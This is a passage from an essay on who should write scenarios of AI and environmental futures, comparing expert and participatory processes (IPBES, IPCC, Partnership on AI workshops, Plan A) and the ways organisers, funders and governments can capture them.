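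A government's planning scenarios need more justification, because they are paid for with public money and may inform many decisions. If the set omits loneliness, as the British one largely does, civil servants in a dozen departments may overlook it. The Government Office for Science could ask members of the public which variables to track, since answering doesn't require technical knowledge. The office doesn't need a mandate for each scenario, because it doesn't recommend any of them and ministers answer to Parliament for what they do next. If the government declared one of the five scenarios to be its vision for Britain, that would be a political choice, and the public should have a say in it.

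An intergovernmental reference set of scenarios needs the most justification. Every few years the IPCC assesses a large number of climate scenarios and groups them so that people can compare them. According to One Earth's *New paper proposes next generation Earth system modeling frameworks*, the choice of these pathways influences how people see climate futures, assess risks and decide what to do. Once ministries, companies and researchers all use the same set, an outsider will have trouble getting anyone to use a rival scenario, so the freedom to write one no longer does much to justify the set.

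If the UN ever commissions such a set for AI, people from every region should help choose the goals before experts draw any paths, and the final document should record who disagreed and why. Government approval wouldn't be enough, because some governments don't represent their people, and Indigenous peoples and other minorities often disagree with the states they live in. Seeking universal agreement can also make the document less useful. Edenhofer and Kowarsch note that some environmental assessments won acceptance by weakening or avoiding the most controversial points, which are usually the ones decision-makers most need to understand.

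## Can an open process produce a future precise enough to use?

An exercise can be fair to everyone and still produce nothing a minister could act on. People who prefer that experts write the scenarios say open processes take years, cost too much and ask residents about technology they don't understand. They also say mixed groups agree only on statements vague enough for everyone to accept.

A process that is open in principle can still leave people out. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, unions and civil society groups, concedes in *Responsible AI Takes Shape* that global meetings on AI governance, including its own, often remain prohibitive in practice for civil society groups and people from the Global South. Including them might well have changed the results, because the organisation finds that optimism about AI varies with a country's growth. Where growth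 has stalled, people often see AI as a chance to restart it, while in established labour markets they see it mostly as a risk.

### Applause lights

In 2025, while preparing the scenario that became *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project challenged anyone with a policy for advanced AI to write it out as a story. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* says many proposals fail when their supporters try this. Some turn out to be "applause lights", which appeal to values nobody opposes and contain little else. The project's example is a call for the democratic, multinational development of AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. The person making the call may have no clear idea beyond liking democracy. To write the story, they would have to decide, for example, which countries vote and what happens when one of them loses a vote and carries on anyway. The project accepts that some proposals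 of this kind have real content.

Writing a story also exposed a gap in the project's plan. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. It realised that a robust deal would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, much of which didn't exist. So it went back and added a crash programme to develop that technology, which also changed what it wanted governments to do now.

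The public workshops were partly vague, since people mostly asked for things that hardly anyone opposes. But the task seems to have caused this more than the people did. When the Berlin volunteers had to write a plausible story, they found they couldn't reach their utopia without breaking up monopolies. *Plan A* was written by specialists, yet it leaves out how the two superpowers would settle a disagreement. The AI Futures Project says that even a one-page scenario is better than nothing, and a group of residents could write one in an afternoon.

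The test itself also depends on values. The project advises writers to keep asking whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone in the story has already done whatever best serves their interests, so a writer has to decide what those interests are. One reader objected that some leaders act on ego or whim, so a televised insult could shift American policy even though the country's incentives hadn't changed. Residents could similarly object to a writer's assumptions about them. A writer who assumes that people work only for money will write a plausible story in which a dividend makes them happy, and the people who would receive the dividend are in the best position to correct it.

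### What took IPBES so long

IPBES's record seems to support the complaint about time:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2016 | Governments approve an assessment that finds gaps in existing scenarios |
| September 2017 | 73 people develop visions for nature in Auckland |
| March to October 2019 | Researchers hold four workshops on scenarios and models |
| July 2022 | Governments welcome progress on the Nature Futures Framework |
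| August 2023 | IPBES presents guidance on using the framework |
| 2028 | IPBES expects to finish its second global assessment |

In July 2022 the guidance was still a draft. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 July 2022* (2022) records that governments asked scientists to speed up new scenarios and to test the framework with Indigenous peoples and local communities. IPBES presented the guidance 13 months later in an information document, a weaker step than adopting it. IISD's *IPBES assessments seek to inform action to combat biodiversity loss* is the source for the date of the global assessment.

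The guidance arrived seven and a half years after governments approved the 2016 assessment. In February 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had not yet beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. By August 2023, ChatGPT had been public for nine months. A group working on AI futures over the same period would have seen its subject change greatly before it finished.

However, the public part took very little of that time. The Auckland workshop lasted five days, and IPBES held its first dialogues with Indigenous peoples about the framework over two months in 2021. Most of the time went to developing methods, reviewing drafts and waiting for plenary meetings, and the pandemic probably added delays. A body that met more often could keep the workshops and still finish much sooner. Expert work on AI also goes out of date quickly; the Government Office for Science replaced its 2023 scenarios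 in 2026.

Even after seven years of work, the *Methodological Guidance for using the Nature Futures Framework* does not specify how many scenarios to write or which methods to use. This lets both a fishing village and a national ministry use the framework, but it makes their results hard to compare.

### From a story to a model

Policymakers often want numbers, so somebody has to turn the participants' story into a model. *Towards a better future for biodiversity and people* (Kim, Peterson and colleagues, 2023) explains how modellers could do this with the Nature Futures Framework. The river valley with a dam, farms and a community whose ancestors are buried on the bank can illustrate the steps.

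1. **Storyline.** Participants describe the future they want. Here, the community governs the valley and the dam releases water for spawning fish and for ceremonies.
2. **Drivers.** Modellers pick out whatever would cause change. Direct drivers, such as water releases and the area of farmland, act on nature itself. Indirect drivers, such as land rights and subsidies, act through people's decisions.
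3. **Indicators.** Modellers choose what to measure, such as the number of fish species or the share of households with safe drinking water. Kim and colleagues say they should ideally choose these together with the people who have a stake in the results.
4. **Parameters.** Modellers put numbers on the links, such as how many more fish survive for each extra day of high water. The numbers can come from past data, from known biology or from the experience of experts and local people.
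5. **Simulation.** A computer projects the valley forward under different policies.
6. **Return.** Participants look at the results and say whether this is the valley they described. If it isn't, the modellers revise the drivers or the indicators and run the model again.

An open process can produce a precise result on a small scale. In the Thadee watershed in southern Thailand, rubber plantations had replaced natural forest and damaged the water supply. IPBES's *methodological assessment report on scenarios and models of biodiversity and ecosystem services* (2016) describes how local stakeholders and scientists together wrote land-use scenarios for 2030, one favouring development and one favouring conservation. Models then estimated how much soil would wash into the rivers with 1,900, 2,800 or 3,800 millimetres of rain a year. The conservation scenario produced much less sediment. Scientists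 and local decision-makers used the results to choose where to protect or replant forest, and the municipality agreed to find a way of collecting a conservation fee. The process had the advantage of dealing with a single watershed, a clear problem and well-understood physics.

Values without numbers tend to be left out. To place the valley on the framework's three axes, modellers need one score for each, which they get by combining indicators. Suppose the valley scores 80 out of 100 for the fish species used in ceremonies, 70 for people's freedom to fish in traditional ways and 15 for how many children know the ceremonies. Its average score for "nature as culture" is 55. If nobody has counted the children, the score rises to 75 because only the other two indicators are averaged. The framework keeps the three kinds of value separate, but modellers still average within each one.

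Data are often missing. Kim and colleagues give a table of example indicators, ten of which come from existing international sets. Seven of those ten, such as undernourishment and species saved from extinction, apply to all three perspectives. Two are specific to nature as culture, one to nature for society and none to nature for nature. The table's other indicators are aspirational and have no global data, so most of the indicators that distinguish one perspective from another are not yet measured worldwide.

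Modellers also understand least about how relational values affect everything else. On the coast of British Columbia, for instance, western red cedar connects a community's practices, spiritual traditions and long-term livelihood. Kim and colleagues knew of no model that included links of this kind. One of the two existing indicators for nature as culture records whether people can carry on traditional occupations without restriction, but not what those occupations mean to them. A model without these links would show the full cost of a policy that protects the cedar for the community's sake, but only part of its benefit.

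Models of AI's effects probably have the same bias, because economists can count nurses much more easily than they can measure what a nurse means to a patient.

### Two futures in Washington

The Partnership on AI avoided some of these delays by giving people the futures and asking them to negotiate what actions to take. The Partnership and the Windfall Trust brought 46 people to Washington on 29 and 30 July 2026. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) reports that about a third were from industry, including leading AI labs. Most of the others were from unions and civil society groups, and several guests came from international and development bodies.

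Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* (2026) describes two versions of 2030 that the organisers had prepared, drawing partly on the four scenarios in the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. In the "Slow" future, AI improves more and more slowly and mostly affects knowledge work. More people have too few hours, contract work or unpredictable pay, but unemployment figures don't rise enough to prompt governments to act. In the "Fast" future, AI and robots improve so quickly that jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, and the gains go to people who own assets.

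The organisers also brought a starter list of actions. A committee recruited by Partnership on AI from unions, civil society, industry and universities had advised on the material. Participants worked backwards from both futures to decide what people should start doing in 2026, changed and added to the list, and voted on the most promising proposals. They did not have to describe a good future. Both futures they were given are troubling, and the aim, broadly shared prosperity, came from the organisation's earlier work. Hardly anyone would campaign against that aim, so stating it conveys little.

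Some of the results were more specific than the aim. In the American discussions, people supported expanding Medicare and Social Security into services that don't depend on having a job, because in the Fast future there might be no time to create new programmes. They also supported taxing the wealth that AI generates but didn't back any single method, so a finance ministry would still have to work out most of the details. In the global discussions, people favoured open AI models trained on local data and languages, and worker protections written into public procurement rules.

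Americans generally made training a priority in both futures, while global participants were more likely to think it suited the Slow one. The AI Futures Project uses retraining as an example of a bad analogy with earlier technologies, because AI that can do all knowledge work might soon do the jobs that displaced workers had retrained for. That worry seems reasonable for the Fast future. Many participants were uneasy that their solutions might be too small for it, and they probably wouldn't have noticed this if the organisers had asked only about their hopes.

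Some groups also wanted triggers that would automatically expand unemployment insurance, while others replied that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis. Some Americans opposed government stakes in leading AI companies. In the global discussions, the strongest resistance was to pausing AI agents already in use so that people could review their effects. The organisers promised not to attribute views to anyone, which helps people speak frankly but means readers can't tell whether the labs or the unions objected.

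The project was due to take less than a year, from the committee's launch to the final recommendations. Partnership on AI planned to write the recommendations after further consultation, and the Windfall Trust was to write the report on the two futures. Much of the precision would therefore be added after the participants had left.

A group of specialists can produce numerical predictions in the same two days. At Threshold 2030, held in Boston in October 2024, 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters worked from three AI scenarios they were given. The *Conference Report* describes how they built economic models and made predictions for 2030. A government can use those predictions to estimate how AI might affect productivity, but not to learn how much unemployment its citizens would accept in exchange.

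### Who goes first

One option is to show people finished futures. For its first AI scenarios, the Government Office for Science had specialists write five futures, then commissioned research on how the public saw them, according to its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. This gives people something coherent to react to, but the variables are already fixed by then, so someone mainly worried about loneliness can only hope that the next edition will include it.

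Organisers have a good reason to supply a starting point. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, the proceedings of RAND's backcasting workshop, warns that people may struggle to imagine changes as large as those AI makes possible. The workshop's organisers gave 12 participants two futures in which AI helps humanity flourish, and added lessons from history to make large changes easier to picture. By supplying these futures, the organisers also decided what flourishing looks like.

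IPBES started with participants in Auckland, and researchers then spent years working out how to arrange their seven visions. *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, describes a common compromise in which participants choose the most important trends, and experts write the scenarios and bring them back for comment. The writing is then a "black box" to the participants. Their local knowledge can be hard for scenario experts to get elsewhere, but participants who don't know a field well may imagine futures with little connection to how the world works.

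Repeated exchange deals with both problems better. In South Africa, officials, scientists and other interested parties consult one another on how to manage coastal fisheries and how much fish people may catch. IPBES reports that the forecasts look about 20 years ahead and that the government updates them every two to four years. The process produces an exact catch limit, and anyone who loses the argument can return with evidence of what has happened to the fish since. This requires a permanent institution and people who have the means to keep attending. For AI, the rounds would also have to be much shorter, perhaps a few weeks each. In each round, residents would choose the concerns, specialists would write a short scenario, and residents could then reject it.

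### Letting ChatGPT write the draft

Short rounds would be easier if the writing took less time. Ramírez, Lang and colleagues (2025) say in *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios* that scenario planning can take too much time and money, and they propose a quicker method that uses AI. Persson and colleagues tried something similar in the Swedish city of Borås, where ten managers from the municipal energy and environmental company spent a day on the future of recycling.

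The managers split into two groups and discussed a ready-made scenario. Each group then chose one option from each of seven themes, such as who manages most of the waste and whether energy is cheap. Five themes had two options and two had three, which gave 288 possible combinations. A facilitator turned the choices into instructions for ChatGPT 3.5, which wrote drafts while the managers listened to a presentation. The managers and facilitators then discussed and revised the drafts.

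Six of the ten managers answered a survey afterwards. They tended to agree that creating a scenario gave them some sense of ownership and that ChatGPT had added value, but they were less sure that the method was clear. Only half thought their own scenario captured the future best, which is reassuring because people might be expected to favour a future they helped write. No group did the exercise without AI, so the sense of ownership may have come from choosing the themes or from spending a day on the subject.

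ChatGPT's drafts contain judgements that weren't in the instructions. One group had chosen a future where the public sector manages most of the waste, and ChatGPT wrote that this made the system more efficient and sustainable. The other had chosen one where producers and private companies do, and ChatGPT wrote that this led to poor coordination and inefficiency. The second group had also chosen volatile energy prices and more complicated sorting, so ChatGPT may have been matching the negative tone of those choices. In one scenario, it described as positive a development that some managers thought was bad, which started a useful discussion.

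Persson and colleagues conclude that AI should be a co-pilot and not an autopilot. They acknowledge that they replaced one black box, the scenario expert, with another that has its own biases. They also worry that AI trained on existing text will struggle to produce anything new and will make people's ideas more alike. Today's models write far better than ChatGPT 3.5, but a more persuasive story could make it harder to spot a judgement hidden in it. One precaution would be to have the AI write each future twice, once as someone who welcomes it and once as someone who dreads it, and ask participants what each version gets wrong.

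### When experts work alone

The AI Futures Project acknowledges weaknesses in its own method. A scenario follows a single path, and readers can't easily tell which details its writers are sure of. Detail also makes a future easier to imagine, and people tend to think that easily imagined events are more likely. The project recommends notes, outside reviewers, and several scenarios with different starting points. These are good ways to catch factual mistakes, but reviewers who share most of the writers' values won't notice when a scenario assumes those values.

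Experts' scenarios can also go unused. IPBES found in 2016 that several barriers had prevented the widespread use of scenarios and models. Persson and colleagues cite research suggesting that decision-makers who feel no ownership of a scenario are unlikely to act on it. But researchers have used the climate scenarios behind the IPCC's 2014 assessment extensively, even though few outsiders were involved in making them. Those researchers needed common inputs for their models and didn't have to live by anyone's idea of a good life, whereas people under *Plan A* would.

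## Who can capture the process?

People have a reason to steer scenarios that governments act on. Capture can happen in a workshop of farmers as well as in one of specialists, though the methods differ. Capture is often hard to tell from haste, because an organiser with two days and a small budget may make the same choices as one with a stake in the outcome.

### Participation on the organiser's terms

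The best count of how much power organisers share comes from a neighbouring field, AI design. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) examined 80 papers whose authors reported using participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of those authors.

| What the project teams did | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Chose the participants themselves | 74 |
| Collected preferences or values, for example through interviews or role play | 68 |
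| Met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Let participants help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Let participants influence the underlying model | 8 |
| Kept community members involved throughout | 3 |
| Let participants rule out AI | 0 |

In 57 of the 68 projects that collected preferences, the team consulted people only once. Most participants commented on a system whose purpose others had already decided, or on its screens and explanations.

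Other sources give slightly different figures from the original paper. Yang and Delgado (2024), summarising their own paper under the same title, say that project teams set the criteria for choosing participants in 94 per cent of projects and that 5 per cent let people reject AI. Thys, Gutierrez Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating AI Boundaries Through Participatory Futuring*, repeat both numbers and add that 85 per cent of participation came only after the scope was fixed. The original paper reports that teams set the criteria in 74 projects (92.5 per cent) and that no project let people reject AI. The 85 per cent is the 68 projects that collected preferences, mostly after the team had fixed the scope or only about the interface. The difference between 5 per cent and none matters most, because 5 per cent would mean that people could have rejected AI in four projects.

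The count of zero may partly reflect how Delgado and colleagues searched. They looked for papers that described the design of an AI system, so they would probably have missed a project whose participants persuaded the team not to build one.

Most of the exclusion seems to come from practical pressures rather than a plot. Interviewees described short deadlines, little money and managers with targets to meet, and some felt guilty about the people they had left out. But some commercial projects were captured in the ordinary sense, because they had to bring in people to suit the business, and one had to include the sponsors who had helped pay for it.

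### Six places to steer a workshop

The first way to capture the process is to control the question. Interviewees said that they could often discuss with participants how to deploy AI, but not whether to. Sharvari Bondre, writing for the Institute for Ethics in AI in Munich, argues that people can refuse a system only if they take part from the time the problem is defined. The obvious safeguard is to let participants set the agenda. East Belgium, a small German-speaking region, has done this since 2019. A standing council of 24 residents, drawn by lot from former members of citizens' assemblies, chooses the subjects for new assemblies, and the regional parliament has to respond. Ministers therefore don't choose the question, although parliament still decides what becomes law. Nobody seems to have tried this for AI futures.

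Organisers also choose the participants. One interviewee described recruiting as "just talk to some of your friends". Other teams used stand-ins, such as company employees from the same background as the intended users, or actors playing patients. Selection by lot prevents hand-picking, but Bailey Flanigan and her co-authors reported in *Nature* in 2021 that typically only 2 to 5 per cent of people invited accept. Organisers then use quotas, which can correct the balance on traits they measure, such as age and education, but not on interest in the subject, which is probably the trait that matters most for AI.

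Briefing materials are easier to slant. In 2007 a court found the British government's consultation on nuclear power unfair, so the government held another. It hired a research firm to run events around the country for roughly a thousand people. Greenpeace complained about the information given to participants, and in October 2008 the market research industry's standards board agreed that some of it was misleading or unbalanced enough to risk leading people towards a particular answer. The government had already announced its support for new reactors that January.

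The usual safeguard in facilitation is to hire an outside firm. The government did so in this case, but it was also the firm's client. Delgado and colleagues found a similar arrangement in AI projects, where user experience specialists worked between the engineers and the public and often decided who took part and what they did. One engineer recalled hardly getting to talk to the participants. The specialists may have been scrupulous, but the engineers learned about the public mostly through them.

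A scenario exercise can be captured after the workshop, when someone edits the results. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, 150 people chosen by lot, delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three outright and weakened others. The members met again in early 2021 and gave the government's treatment of their proposals an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. The lottery had protected the choice of members, but it didn't stop the government from changing their proposals. Because the members had a public platform, though, everyone could see what had happened to their work.

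Organisers can also present attendance as endorsement. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (Gautam, 2024) describes a "facade of democratization" that gives people no real power. Delgado and colleagues argue that some participation can be worse than none, because it may crowd out a more serious kind. An organiser can list invited critics as participants if they come, or say they had their chance if they stay away.

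### The boycott of the Food Systems Summit

Hundreds of groups faced that choice over the UN Food Systems Summit of September 2021. In 2019 the UN signed a partnership with the World Economic Forum, whose members are large companies. Later that year the secretary-general made Agnes Kalibata, president of the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa, his special envoy for the summit. The Gates and Rockefeller foundations had set up the alliance to promote commercial seed and fertiliser, among other things. In early 2020, 176 organisations from 83 countries asked the secretary-general to withdraw the appointment, but he did not.

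The critics mainly objected that the summit framed hunger as a problem of technology and investment and left corporate power off the agenda. Three current and former UN special rapporteurs on the right to food published similar criticisms, and the expert panel IPES-Food withdrew two months before the summit.

The organisers replied that this was the most open summit the UN had held, with national dialogues in more than 140 countries. They also had a reasonable argument for inviting companies, which grow, ship and sell much of the world's food and would have to change for any reform to work.

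Both sides were probably right about the facts they cited. Many people took part, but they had little control over the outcome, because governments didn't negotiate a final text and the secretary-general issued his own statement. The lack of a negotiated text also makes it hard to show how much the companies gained. Critics could document who had access, but nobody could compare drafts to see whose wording survived. One of the better-known results, an international coalition to provide school meals, isn't an obvious corporate victory.

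Groups boycotting the 2021 UN Food Systems Summit held a rival event that July, mostly online, which drew about 9,000 people. It didn't change the summit's programme, but it kept the organisers from counting the absent groups as supporters and put the disagreement on record. The event depended on farmers' and Indigenous organisations that had worked together at the UN for years, and people who object to an AI exercise have few networks like that.

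### How experts come to agree too easily

Specialists can narrow a scenario even without a sponsor. *From fAIrplay to climate wars* (Pereira, Morrow and colleagues, 2021) observes that "tight clusters" of scientists have tended to write the storylines behind climate scenarios. They cared mainly about whether a future was plausible and whether modellers could quantify it. The best-known set, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, leaves out, by design, how people might change their behaviour in response to climate change.

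Nearly all the modelled routes to 1.5°C rely on decades of growing crops for energy and burying the carbon, starting in about 2030. Pereira and colleagues cite critics who call this "magical thinking", because policymakers may mistake a convenient assumption for a plan. No bribery was needed to produce this reliance, because power stations that bury carbon are easier to model than riots.

In May 2019, Pereira and colleagues tried a different mix of people, bringing 19 participants, including three science-fiction writers, to Annapolis, Maryland, for five days. The host centre preferred participants who hadn't worked with the organisers before. Its rules allowed any viewpoint from the meeting to go into later publications, and everyone could be a co-author. At unpredictable moments, the facilitator gave the groups cards, each with a surprise event to fit into their story.

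The groups identified four forces that existing scenarios usually leave out: social unrest, trust in institutions, the motivation to cut emissions, and the danger that a technical fix would weaken that motivation. This is limited evidence that outsiders notice what a close circle misses, since the organisers had designed the workshop to look for such forces. In addition, 11 of the 19 participants were based in the United States, and all but the novelists came from research or policy.

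Companies have more direct reasons to shape visions of the future. Shell began using scenarios in the late 1960s, and business schools still teach how they prepared its managers for the oil shock of 1973. In *Ghost in a Shell* (2020), the historian Jenny Andersson argues that the scenarios also helped to shape what others expected, including the place of an oil company in the future. Shell faced oil-producing states that wanted control of their reserves and an environmental movement that talked about limits to growth.

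In Shell's 2018 *Sky* scenario, the world's energy system reaches net-zero emissions in 2070 with the help of some 10,000 large carbon capture and storage plants. Shell presents its scenarios as possibilities, not predictions or plans, but a reader who accepts *Sky* as the ambitious option will think there is time to sell much more oil.

A rival analysis worked quite well for energy scenarios. In 2022 a team led by the physicist Robert Brecha applied the same climate test to scenarios from Shell, BP, the Norwegian oil company Equinor and the International Energy Agency. Most of them, including Shell's, were inconsistent with the Paris Agreement. The test was possible because the scenarios contained emissions figures and the agreement contains a temperature goal. An AI company's account of a good future would be harder to test, since no treaty sets a limit on unemployment or concentrated power.

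### Money, old employers and access

The usual safeguard against a funder's influence is to disclose the funding. Readers need to know who paid because funding can influence conclusions. A 2017 Cochrane review of research on drugs and medical devices found that industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies.

But disclosure doesn't remove the bias. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Publishing funding sources is therefore most useful to people with time to check the work, such as a rival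 team.

Secrecy is still worse. Epoch AI, a research group, hired mathematicians to write problems for FrontierMath, a test of AI. In early 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems, and that many of the mathematicians hadn't known. Epoch's contract had kept it from disclosing OpenAI's role earlier. Nobody showed that the money had distorted the test, but some contributors might have declined to take part if they had been told.

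Former employers matter for the same reason. Kokotajlo was willing to lose money by refusing the kind of agreement that other people leaving OpenAI had signed. Publicity helped, but only after he had refused. When journalists reported on the agreements in May 2024, the company told former staff that it wouldn't enforce them.

Access to the labs is probably the hardest influence to trace. Writers who want to describe AI companies realistically need insiders to talk to them, and may soften a passage to keep those insiders talking. Writers without contacts will be freer but may get the details wrong. A sensible group of authors would include both kinds.

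### When governments edit the summary

Governments steer IPBES assessments through a formal procedure. They first approve a scoping report that fixes an assessment's subject and chapters. In December 2024, for example, they agreed on five chapters for the second global assessment, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–16 December 2024* (2024). Once the experts have finished, delegates go through the summary, but not the chapters, line by line until nobody objects. In 2022, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, they approved the summary of the values assessment but only "accepted" its chapters, meaning they hadn't negotiated them word by word.

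This gives governments a reason to stand by the result, but it also lets them argue over any phrase that might disadvantage them. When they approved the first thematic assessment, on pollinators, in 2016, they fought over the term "biocultural diversity", which ties the variety of nature to the variety of human cultures. Hughes and Vadrot argue in *Weighting the World* that a struggle like this helps shape the concept itself. The term implies that protecting bees may involve protecting the people who live among them, which presumably worried governments with land disputes.

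The consent dispute at the February 2026 meeting was about who is entitled to free, prior and informed consent. According to Imperial College London's *The rights of Indigenous Peoples and local communities in Global Biodiversity Negotiations*, this principle amounts to a veto over projects that affect a community. *Stakeholder participation in IPBES* describes an older version of the problem, in which governments regard Indigenous peoples' rights to their territories as a domestic matter, making them difficult even to raise.

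The best-documented case of governments cutting a text comes from the IPCC, which approves its summaries in the same way. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates removed figures showing emissions by country income group, because the figures might have been used against them in the climate negotiations. The economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the work on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that he could get his section approved only by deleting almost 75 per cent of its text. The deleted material stayed in the full report, so anyone could see what had been cut from the summary.

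Governments can also weaken an assessment after approving it. When an advisory body to the UN's biodiversity convention discussed how to respond to recent IPBES assessments, Argentina, Brazil and Russia proposed that the draft decision merely "take note of" them, Third World Network reports. Argentina called the assessments unbalanced and too prescriptive.

### Working inside the values assessment

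*Diverse values of nature for sustainability* explains that IPBES chose people to write its values assessment after an open call for nominations, and tried to balance gender, region and expertise. That is a fairly strong safeguard against a closed group controlling the assessment, but the Indigenous scholars who were selected still found limits when they took part.

Huambachano, Nemogá Soto and Mwampamba (2025) write as Indigenous scholars and specialists in Indigenous and local knowledge who worked on the assessment's third chapter. In *Making Room for Meaningful Inclusion of Indigenous and Local Knowledge*, they credit IPBES with significant steps and say their own experience shows the value of including Indigenous peoples. They say future assessments should actively involve Indigenous peoples along with their knowledge systems. According to *Inclusion in Body and Mind* (Subramanian, Kelemen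 and colleagues, 2025), an assessment includes people in mind when it represents their knowledge, and in body when they take part themselves and can bring in their own networks.

The *Review of the inclusion of Indigenous and local knowledge* (IPBES, 2023) gives more detail about what went wrong. It reports a survey of 16 members of Indigenous peoples and local communities and 18 authors from three assessments. Huambachano and Mwampamba were among the respondents, so the two accounts aren't independent. Respondents said that scientists from outside these communities often interpreted Indigenous knowledge through a scientific lens. Authors who worked on this knowledge had to keep justifying their methods to colleagues, which added to their workload and may have discouraged others. According to one comment, Indigenous and local knowledge contributed to the values assessment mainly on the themes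 of future scenarios and Earth stewardship, yet no Indigenous author helped write those sections.

The evidence was also mostly academic work in English from Western Europe, Canada and the United States, according to *Geographic and epistemic pluralism in the sources of evidence*.

Respondents also said that Indigenous knowledge can become weaker in the summary for policymakers, partly because it is so varied and the summary is so short. Of the authors who rated their summaries, seven saw some representation of Indigenous knowledge, five thought it was well represented, and one thought it was represented in great detail. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *How Indigenous Peoples and local communities can have a greater say* (2026) describes a later study by Maria Tengö and her co-authors, which also identifies synthesis as the stage where diversity often disappears. So a process that is open at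 the start can lose the diversity it brought in when someone writes the key messages, even if no one intends it.

Tengö and her co-authors recommend Indigenous leadership and spaces where people can contest ideas. The philosopher Kyle Whyte asked for something similar when he opened the 2023 plenary. Future Earth's *Indigenous Inclusion in Science-Policy* (2023) quotes him saying that Indigenous peoples must be able to "institute knowledge systems" at IPBES, which goes well beyond advising.

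IPBES has made some progress in including Indigenous peoples and local communities. It held one dialogue workshop with them for its 2019 global assessment and three for the values assessment. Respondents to the survey had suggested a dedicated chapter on Indigenous and local knowledge in every assessment, and the second global assessment will have a chapter on different knowledge systems and the role of Indigenous peoples. It won't be clear until 2028 whether its authors can keep that chapter's content in the summary.

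A minority report would help at this stage, and there is a precedent. In 2008, 58 governments endorsed an international assessment of agricultural science, while Australia, Canada and the United States put their reservations in an annex. Readers could see what the three disputed, and the other governments didn't have to weaken the text to win their agreement. The drawback is that the three were then free to ignore the assessment. Thys and colleagues propose a version for AI, in which mixed groups sort uses of AI into permitted, conditional and prohibited, and record any remaining disagreements in the final document. They illustrate it with a hypothetical university deciding whether AI may grade essays, and haven't yet shown how it works with real people.

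### Which capture is easier to see

An expert exercise is probably easier to capture than an assembly, because it has fewer people to win over. *Plan A* has six authors, and one persuasive friend or funder could have changed a good deal of it. Someone who wanted to control a vote in an assembly of 150 would have to win over 76 members, but could instead influence the one official who writes the question or the firm that prepares the briefing. A large and varied membership protects an exercise only if those jobs are open too.

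Capture by experts is generally easier to detect, though, because experts sign their work, readers can look up their employers, and critics can attack the argument line by line, as Krier and others did with *Plan A*. It is harder to detect when the experts and their reviewers share a background.

The result of a participatory exercise appears under the participants' names, and an outsider sees only that 150 ordinary people agreed. The French and British cases became public because people who had attended, or a campaign group with lawyers and time, were free to complain. Organisers who promise confidentiality, as the Partnership on AI did in Washington, make such complaints harder.

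Workshop organizers could reduce the risk of capture with little effort by publishing the question as participants first received it, the briefing, and the rejected proposals. Outsiders could then check a workshop's report against these materials, as they can already check an IPBES summary against the chapters it is based on.
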